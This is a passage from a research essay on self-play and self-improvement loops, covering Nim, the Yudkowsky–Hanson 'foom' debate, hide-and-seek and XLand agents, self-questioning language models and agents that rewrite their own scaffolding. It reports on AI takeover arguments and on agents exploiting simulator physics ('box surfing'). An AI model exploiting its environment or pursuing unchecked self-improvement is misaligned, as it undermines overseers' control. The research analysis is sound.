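| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, no better than guessing |

Search didn't make up for this. The opening position with seven heaps has three winning moves, and the program found none of them in more than four million simulations. In one position with five heaps, the network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%, and four million simulations didn't find the right one. For a while the seven-heap program still got better at beating its earlier versions, so its rating rose even though it had hardly learned which positions were winning.

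Zhou and Riis think the trouble is parity, whether a count is odd or even. Part of a Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding one heap can make it impossible to tell. A network that has learned half of the rule may therefore do no better than one that has learned nothing, and its search then produces bad training examples.

Two control experiments in the paper, published in *Machine Learning* in 2026, help distinguish this explanation from others. The first replaced the network with lookup tables that stored what the program had learned about each position. With five heaps, the tables were about twice as good as the network at choosing moves. The second gave each player separate heaps, which makes parity irrelevant, and the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds.

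These results support the explanation, but Zhou and Riis say explicitly that they haven't proved self-play can't master Nim. They used a small network and trained it on batches of 100 games, whereas AlphaZero played tens of millions. The lookup table was also no better than the network at judging who was winning, so parity may not account for all the errors.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that one restricted class of shallow networks can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. Ordinary networks fall outside that class, so the proof doesn't directly explain the earlier failure. Riis also found a workaround, which is to show the network the previous position as well as the current one. If the previous position had an even count in every column, the network only has to undo what the opponent changed. In tests with 20 heaps and a million worked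 examples, a network that saw both positions learned to do this, while one that saw only the current position mostly failed. Riis left open whether a program could discover the workaround through self-play.

A network can represent the rule on a small board. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights come directly from the rule instead of from training. It never loses from any of the 448 winnable positions with three heaps of up to seven counters. So for boards of that size, at least, the difficulty is finding the right weights.

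Zhou and Riis describe the general problem by distinguishing a champion from an expert. A champion wins from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering the game toward familiar positions, while an expert finds the best move in any legal position. Self-play rewards a program for becoming a champion. They cite a game against Stockfish played by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. In one position White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela failed to find the checkmate after searching more than a million positions. Traditional chess programs usually find such checkmates almost instantly.

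### The 2017 argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing for years about whether one AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because broad ability depends on a huge amount of accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts, which no single project could develop alone. When AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017, Yudkowsky saw it as evidence against Hanson's view.

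In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. A single lab built it with a fairly simple design. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that these results would be unexpected if progress had to be slow and specific to each domain.

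Hanson replied that computer science had been producing simple, general tools for decades. Computers are superhuman at sorting lists, for example, and linear regression works in many fields. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but most real problems still require complicated combinations of such tools. Hanson saw no reason to think that it was the last tool needed, or close to the last.

Yudkowsky was right that accumulated human knowledge had turned out to matter much less in Go than it had seemed to. But that doesn't show how much it matters in fields where a program can't play millions of games against itself. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and noted that people, too, had needed centuries to learn Go, even though everything they needed to know was on the board. This is good evidence that people learn slowly, but it doesn't show that a program could learn medicine, for example,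 without waiting for the results of experiments.

Yudkowsky's case rests on the method, which was general enough to work on several games, while Hanson was asking about the range of tasks that one system could do. The method's later use in matrix multiplication and formal proof is some evidence for Yudkowsky, because it went well beyond games. But that expansion took several years and a new project each time, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

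Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson treated AlphaGo Zero as an example of the self-improvement in Good's argument. Yudkowsky stressed that Go programs had improved this quickly without it, because people had found a better and simpler design. Hanson said that the complexity of the most broadly capable systems, starting with the human brain, would be better evidence. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* adds that evidence of big, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind, particularly evidence of important design differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

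## Self-play in simulated worlds, and tests of what it teaches

A program that plays only Go never has to find its way around a room or move an object. Some researchers therefore moved self-play into simulated worlds with walls, objects and simple physics, hoping that competition would teach skills useful outside the game.

### Opponents as teachers

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, introduce the idea of an autocurriculum with a one-player version of Go. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If there is an opponent, each player faces a harder problem whenever the other improves. The autocurriculum is the resulting series of problems. It has no fixed end, although Leibo and colleagues claim only that the problems may keep getting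 more complex under certain conditions.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had already found, in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, that self-play can produce behavior much more complex than its environment. Their simulated fighters learned to tackle, duck and fool opponents in fairly simple arenas. Self-play also keeps the difficulty about right, since each agent faces opponents of similar skill.

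*Neural MMO* (2019), a paper about a simulated world with many competing agents, is more cautious. It describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", and compares worlds to climates, since jungles produce more biodiversity than deserts. On this view, agents competing in a simple world will run out of new things to learn.

### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

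OpenAI ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders got +1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite, and no agent was rewarded for touching a box.

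The agents went through six stages:

1. **Running and chasing.** Hiders ran away and seekers ran after them.
2. **Fort building.** After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them.
3. **Ramp use.** About 75 million games later, seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls of the forts.
4. **Ramp defense.** It took hiders only another 10 million games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there.
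5. **Box surfing.** By 380 million games, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the fort. The simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding came with them.
6. **Surf defense.** Hiders locked all the boxes before building their fort.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defense to be the last stage, so the two that followed surprised them. But they concede that the number of possible strategies is limited and that a seventh stage is unlikely unless someone changes the environment.

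The number of stages also depended on the world. With randomly placed walls, all six appeared, even when each team had only one agent and the number and shape of the boxes never changed. Without those walls, four stages appeared when team sizes varied and only two when each team had one agent. The agents competed in every case, which supports the view that competition magnifies what a world already offers.

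### What hide-and-seek taught

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything more general by training them further on five other tasks, using the same simulator, actions and kinds of object. They compared these agents with networks that started from random weights and with "curious" agents, which had previously been trained with rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. For the counting task, they trained only a new output layer.

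| Task | What the agent had to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go behind a wall and track how many went left and right | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
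| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as networks starting from random weights, but learned slightly more slowly |

The shelter result is the most striking, because the hiders had built shelters for themselves over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that further training couldn't reuse the agents' skills because they were too entangled with everything else the agents had learned. Where hide-and-seek did help, they think the agents reused ways of representing the scene.

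They also tested agents saved at each of the six stages, which shows whether progress in the arms race improved performance on other tasks. On lock and return, scores rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. Counting scores were highest at the first stage and then fell. Scores on the two building tasks depended little on the stage, and agents that had never learned to use a box did about as well as those that had.

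In Chalmers's terms, G is skill at hide-and-seek, and each of these tasks measures a possible H. Memory for places seems to have risen with G, but skill at building didn't. The evidence is unusually direct, but it comes from a small network and mostly from three runs per task. A better training method might also have brought out skills that this one missed.

### Carrying skill across versions of Dota 2

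OpenAI also used self-play on a much larger scale to train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network about a hundred times the size of the hide-and-seek one was trained over ten months. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

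It played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules controlled some of its behavior, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

During those ten months, the game's publisher kept changing the rules and Berner and colleagues kept changing the network. They estimated that starting again after every major change would have taken about 40 months in total. Instead, they developed "surgery", a set of methods for converting a trained network to fit a new design or a new version of the game, and used it more than twenty times.

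Afterward, Berner and colleagues trained a second network from scratch on the final version. With about a fifth of the computation, it learned to win more than 98% of its games against the original. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second network benefited from everything the team had already worked out. But they also found that the original had leveled off at a lower skill, which suggests that old training can become a handicap. Neither network could have played a different game, because their inputs were facts specific to Dota 2, such as the heroes' health.

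### A vast family of games

DeepMind tried training agents on a huge number of games instead of one. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulator that builds each task from a 3D world, a game and other players. Each player has a goal made up of simple relations, such as holding, seeing or being near something. For example, a player might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere or by being near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent. The agent receives its goal as an input, so a single network can play every game.

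During training, a program generated tasks and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The best agent of each generation joined the pool of other players, and the next generation learned partly by imitating it.

After five generations, Stooke and colleagues tested the agent on 11,746 tasks kept out of training. It earned some reward on every task that a person could have solved. This is a low bar, because the agent needed to be in a rewarding position for only one of a task's 900 steps. Its median score is more impressive, at 112% of the best that a reference group of earlier agents could manage.

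The agent kept getting better at both hiding and seeking, although hide-and-seek was not among its training games. Stooke and colleagues think it learned these skills from other games, including ones in which it had to see a player who was busy with something else. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had learned little else from hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek.

When the agent failed, the task usually required something it had never met in training. It once made a ramp out of a slab to reach a higher floor, but it couldn't do so several times in a row. It also fell into chasms and got stuck, because every place in the training worlds had a way out. Half an hour of extra training on a new task raised the agents' average score from 39% to 77% of the maximum of 900 points. Networks that started from random weights reached only 9% in the same time, and most of them never scored.

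DeepMind's next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), could improve at a new task without any change to its weights. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules to XLand about how objects react. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. Some rules were hidden, so AdA had to experiment. It had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. On 30 new hand-designed tasks, it improved between attempts about as quickly as human players did, though the humans' display lagged.

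AdA also failed where its training had gaps. People could solve a task that involved using one object to move another, but AdA couldn't, and such situations rarely came up in XLand. In early tests, human demonstrations didn't make up for such gaps.

AdA learned partly from an earlier agent, as the XLand agents had. When Bauer and colleagues repeated this step with networks of the same size, the first round of teaching helped more than later rounds. The loop therefore had a k below 1, at least on their scale.

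### Competition or variety

XLand's agents had both opponents and a wide range of tasks, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered. AdA's main version trained alone, and its performance on over 80% of the new tasks still improved with more attempts, so an agent can learn to adapt this widely without opponents. Hide-and-seek had shown that competition alone doesn't guarantee this ability.

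Bauer and colleagues also varied the number of tasks. They trained networks of two sizes, each on either 200 million or 25 billion different tasks. The larger set led to higher scores on new tasks, particularly those where the agents did worst, and the difference was greater for the larger network. Making the tasks too simple limited how much a larger network helped.

But variety wasn't enough by itself, because most randomly chosen tasks in XLand were too hard or too easy to learn from. When Stooke and colleagues took an already simplified version of the training and stopped matching tasks to the agent's level, performance on the tasks the agent did worst on fell by about 65%.

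I think these experiments make a fairly good case that agents' skills became about as broad as the tasks they trained on, and that competition didn't broaden them much further. The case is weaker than it looks because AdA's test with more tasks used one run per setting, and the new tasks came from the same generator as the old ones. Hide-and-seek and XLand are also hard to compare directly. XLand's agents could read the goal of a new task, while the hide-and-seek agents had to work it out from the rewards, which could explain some of the difference in transfer. A cleaner experiment would train the same network with the same amount of computation on either one competitive game or many, then give both versions the same tests.

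If breadth does come from the tasks, it matters who supplies them. In XLand, an agent's progress changed which tasks it saw next, but every task drew on a list of objects and relations that people had written, and the agent could not add new kinds of object to that list by becoming more skilled.

### Worlds made by other models

Generative models may be able to supply some of this variety. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, generated 1,000 small software environments based on everyday situations, each with its own tools and database. They trained language-model agents only in these environments, and the agents also improved on three outside benchmarks. *Agent-World* (2026) describes a similar system that also looks for tasks the agent does badly and generates more of them. Its agents did better than strong baselines across 23 benchmarks. Results improved as the environments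 became more diverse, as they had in AdA, which used spheres and cubes rather than software tools.

The closest successor to XLand is SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D video games using only the picture on the screen and simulated keyboard and mouse actions. DeepMind's SIMA Team built it from Gemini, Google's language model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing (*SIMA 2*, 2025). It could carry out tasks in games it hadn't trained on and in realistic scenes generated by another model, Genie 3. It then learned new skills in unfamiliar worlds by attempting tasks that Gemini models set and scored.

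It is harder to say where SIMA 2's breadth came from. Gemini had already learned from an enormous amount of text and images, including material about Minecraft, one of the test games. The SIMA Team partly addressed this by also testing the agent on ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024. Even there, it could draw on general knowledge that no XLand agent had.

The SIMA Team sees a possible "virtuous cycle" between better agents and better world generators. So far, the generators have mostly helped the agents. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a new generator with sound and more advanced physics, which could give agents richer worlds to practice in. To complete the cycle, agents would have to help build the next generator, and it isn't obvious that getting better at Viking survival games would make them better at that.

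## Language models that set themselves problems

AlphaZero's chess network couldn't take a Go board as input, so nothing it had learned from chess could help it play Go. A language model reads and writes text for every task, and it uses the same weights for programming, algebra and questions about history. Practice at programming changes weights that the model also uses for algebra, so a narrow gain could spread to other abilities.

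A language model also starts with broad knowledge, because during pretraining it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including textbooks, computer code and worked problems. This makes transfer more likely but harder to interpret. If a model gets better at algebra after practicing programming, it may have learned to reason in a new way, or the practice may have brought out algebra it already knew, which researchers call elicitation.

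Most loops in this area use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. People usually supply the problems and the correct answers, but since 2025 several groups have had the model supply both.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to set problems and to solve them. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model has to work out whichever of the three is missing:

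- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some inputs, their outputs and a short description, write the program. Python then tests it on other inputs.

For the first two types, a round works like this:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different program and input.
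2. Python runs the program, which supplies the correct output. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The model tries to solve the problem several times, and Python checks the results.
4. A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The problem itself earns 0 if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and otherwise 1 − s, where s is the share that succeeded.
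5. Training adjusts the model's weights using both kinds of reward.

The reward is 0.75 for a problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts and 0.125 for one that it solves in seven of eight. The highest rewards go to problems that the model can only just solve. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one example, a program that returns its input.

They then tested the models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, all written by humans. The table shows average scores before and after training. The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Meta makes the Llama models. 7B means 7 billion weights.

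| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

None of the training problems were in mathematics, yet every Qwen model gained at least twice as many points in mathematics as in coding. In Chalmers's terms, H (here, mathematics) rose faster than G (coding), which hadn't happened in any of the earlier loops.

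Zhao and colleagues contrast this with six models that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems, whose mathematics scores rose by only 0.65 points on average. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because four of the six started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions and already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points.

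Absolute Zero's gain of 15.2 points from the same starting point is still much larger. But its final score of 39.1 is only about two points above the Instruct model's, and the Instruct model never went through the loop. A model trained from that starting point on 484,000 human-selected examples reached 45.8.

The loop is closed in one respect, because the improved model also sets the next problems. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this mattered by running a version that rewarded only the solutions. In that version, the general 7B model's overall score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system. So learning to set better problems accounted for about a fifth of the gain, and the rest came from solving problems. The model did not change the Python checker, the reward formula or the training algorithm, which people had written.

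### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. In place of the code checker, the Solver answers each problem ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. This gives 1 if five answers match and 0.2 if nine do. The system subtracts a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the system keeps those on which three to seven answers matched and trains the Solver to give the most common answer to each. The next round starts with the improved Solver.

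The project page for *R-Zero* gives average mathematics scores for the first three rounds, and the paper adds a fourth for the smaller model.

| Round | Qwen3-4B | Gain | Qwen3-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | | 49.2 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 5.5 | 53.4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 0.4 | 53.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 0.6 | 54.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 46.5 | −2.6 | | |

Estimated directly from these figures, the reinvestment ratio k was about 0.1 from the first round to the second for both models. It was above 1 from the second to the third, but with gains this small that could easily be noise. Much of the first gain didn't depend on training the Challenger. The 8B model still gained 2.7 points when the Solver practiced on problems from an untrained Challenger.

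R-Zero also improved performance outside mathematics. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the 4B model's average rose from 26.3 to 31.2 and the 8B model's from 32.0 to 34.5. But the size of such gains can depend heavily on how researchers run the test. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the project page lists the 4B model at 37.4 before training and 51.5 after, while the paper lists it at 50.6 and 55.5. The gain is 14 points on the project page and 5 in the paper, mostly because the untrained model scores higher in the paper. A model can lose points by putting a correct answer in a form that the scoring program can't read, and training may fix this without improving the model's reasoning. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RLVR's gain in other subjects comes from answer format.

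### Why the loops stall

Every R-Zero model that Huang and colleagues trained for long enough got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round, while the model with 4 billion weights peaked after three.

One likely cause is wrong labels. The Solver's most common answer serves as the label, and it is wrong more often as the problems get harder. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the labels, 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. With Google's Gemini as the judge, the figures for the 4B model were lower, at 71% in the first round, 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth.

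But label errors can't fully explain the decline. The 0.6B model began to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-made data also reduces variety and strengthens existing biases. A version of R-Zero that used one network for both roles peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct. Absolute Zero also uses one network for both roles, but it uses Python to catch mistakes.

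Later studies found that the problems become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that R-Zero's penalty compares only problems within one batch, so the Challenger can repeat problems from earlier rounds. The penalty also compares only wording, so two problems that need the same reasoning can count as different.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's Challenger stagnates early, at about the time the Solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect the stagnation. It attributes the stagnation to the fact that nothing forces a model to write new kinds of problems, whereas the rules of a board game such as Go force players into new positions. As a remedy, it proposes blocking part of the Challenger's vocabulary at random.

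*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a more general account, in which a model stops learning once the loop's data contains nothing more that it can learn, and further training is then like having the model copy its own answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which models got better at answering on the first attempt but gave less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

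Some remedies bring in information from outside the loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a few human examples to keep the Challenger from drifting. Others change the evaluator. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third model as a judge, and *Co-rewarding* takes its labels from a slower-changing copy of the model being trained. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train the problem-setter at all, which makes sense because that training added little to Absolute Zero.

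Researchers have also extended the method to new areas. *Agent0* gives the models tools, and *LongZero* (2026) applies it to reasoning about long documents. *MM-Zero* (2026) has a third role that writes code to draw pictures for the Solver to reason about. In *VisPlay* (2026), three models that handle images and text improved over several rounds. New kinds of material may delay repetition, but several rounds of improvement don't show that a loop can avoid R-Zero's later decline.

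### Reasoning practice from simple games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three games even further from the subjects it tested: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The winner got +1 and the loser −1. Training lasted 400 steps, each using 128 samples of play.

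The training method compares each result with the average for the same game and side, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. Without this correction, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on other tests fell.

| Model | Average on eight reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 → 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base (a Llama model with extra training) | 25.8 → 33.8 |
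| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 → 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (already trained to reason) | 60.4 → 61.8 |

Six of the eight tests are in mathematics. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4B model's score to 43.4, almost as much as training on all three games did. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7.

It is surprising that tic-tac-toe and poker help with competition mathematics, since OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents couldn't even use their building skills to build a different shelter. Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 classify the models' written reasoning and found that late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the game samples and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game samples but only 28% of the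 mathematics solutions.

Elicitation is at least as plausible. A model can't learn algebra from tic-tac-toe, so it must already have had the mathematical knowledge. Base models, which have had little or no training beyond predicting text, also made the largest gains. The two models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason gained two points or less.

The game results look similar. The 4B model won 18.7% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 59.5% afterward, averaged across the three training games and three new ones. But an instruction-tuned model that hadn't trained on the games won 57.6%.

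### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model's scores can rise even when the rewards carry no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model got 49.4% right before training.

| What earned a reward | Change in score |
|---|---|
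| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | +21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | +13.8 |

Part of the explanation is that the model already often worked through problems by writing Python code, which it couldn't run. It got 60.9% of problems right when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. With every kind of worthless reward, the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to about 90% or more.

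In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change the probability of each word. If the limit is 20% either way, a word with a probability of 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08, above the maximum possible probability of 1. For a word this likely, clipping therefore blocks only decreases. Random rewards push equally in both directions, so on balance the model becomes more likely to do what it already did most.

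Other researchers dispute this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to contamination, which means that the test problems were already in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the remaining text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in Qwen that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

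*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of the open model OLMo-2 were trained on the same answers and random rewards, and one gained more than the other. The effect must therefore depend partly on the model being trained, not only on which answers happened to earn rewards. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question still open.

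Whatever the mechanism, these results weaken any claim based mainly on Qwen models and older tests. Most Llama and OLMo models trained with worthless rewards stayed about the same or got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held after the Qwen2.5 models' training data ended, correct rewards were clearly better than the others, which changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

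Some of the gain may not even require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt.

Loops that set their own problems provide some evidence that the gains aren't only elicitation. Absolute Zero improved a Llama model by 3.2 points. SPIRAL improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 2.0 points, but it improved OctoThinker, the Llama model with extra training, by 8.0. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues also trained a model against opponents that moved at random, and its performance collapsed. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the gains were smaller than with self-play. This is good evidence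 that the rewards in SPIRAL mattered, but it doesn't rule out elicitation, because informative rewards may be better at bringing out useful habits.

### Many attempts at the same problem

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with correct rewards. Zhao, the lead author of *Absolute Zero*, is a co-author. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, the original model should solve as many problems as the trained one when both get enough attempts.

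Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures, with both Qwen and Llama models. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

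Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. At least one solution was sound for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved. The pattern was the same in coding, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

These experiments used human-written problems, so they don't directly test Absolute Zero, R-Zero or SPIRAL. The conclusion also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so it appears to have had the ability all along. But even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts, and for someone who needs the answer and can't check it, raising the success rate from 1% to 90% turns a useless model into a very useful one.

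Another reply is that the training was too short or the problems badly chosen. Yue and colleagues tried 32 answers per problem instead of 8, which helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They left open whether much more training would change this. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training expands what a model can reason about. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can also do this.

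### Telling new ability from elicitation

Absolute Zero trained models on code and SPIRAL trained them on games, and both raised scores in mathematics, which neither loop had graded. Memorized test problems can't explain all of this transfer, because Absolute Zero also raised scores on AIME 2025, whose problems were new. The numbers are very small, with the general 7B model going from one problem solved out of 30 to four, and the Coder model from one to three.

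New problems rule out memorized answers but not elicitation, since a model may already have the skills to solve a problem it has never seen. For the small models in these studies, elicitation probably accounts for most of the gain. After training, these models were only slightly better than instruction-tuned models that had not been through the loops, and models trained with R-Zero improved even when many of the labels were wrong. Training on human-written problems with correct answers beat R-Zero by less than one point in mathematics.

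Better evidence of new ability would be a trained model regularly solving recently written problems that its base model never solves in thousands of attempts, even with the best available prompt. Yue and colleagues showed that comparing models over many attempts can detect such a change. They included a model trained by distillation, that is, on the written reasoning of a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. It stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. A self-improving model has no stronger model to copy, so a similar result from Absolute Zero or SPIRAL would be much more surprising.

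The distinction also affects how far such a loop could go. If practice only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, each round leaves less for the next, and going further requires a better base model, which none of these loops produces. R-Zero's first round brought roughly ten times the gain of its second, which is consistent with this explanation. But the gains could also have shrunk because the loop was learning something new until its labels became unreliable. Repeating R-Zero's later rounds with correct labels would be one way to test which explanation is right.

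## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Chalmers used programming ability as an example of G, a capacity that might amplify itself. A program that is good at programming can rewrite itself, and if the new version is a better programmer, it can do the next rewrite. Getting better at Go did not help AlphaZero change its own search method, and R-Zero's models did not change the code that trained them. Since 2023, researchers have built several systems in which the improved program writes the next one. These systems come closer than any earlier loop to testing Chalmers's first premise, although the language model at the center of each one does not change.

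### The model and the program around it

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, often called scaffolding, that controls what the model reads and what happens to its replies. The scaffolding might give the model tools for running commands and editing files, generate several solutions and test them, or save notes between attempts. In the experiments described here, agents rewrite only the scaffolding and leave the model's weights, which hold nearly all of the system's programming knowledge, unchanged.

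This limits how far the loop can go. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in one attempt. Scaffolding that makes five independent attempts and always recognizes a correct one raises the chance to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But if the model has no chance of solving the task, more attempts don't help. Better tools can do somewhat more, for instance by showing the model an error message it wouldn't otherwise see, but the model still has to understand the message. It also has to write every change to the scaffolding.

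### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program they called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so it can work on itself:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The function û scores an improver by the average quality of its solutions to other tasks.

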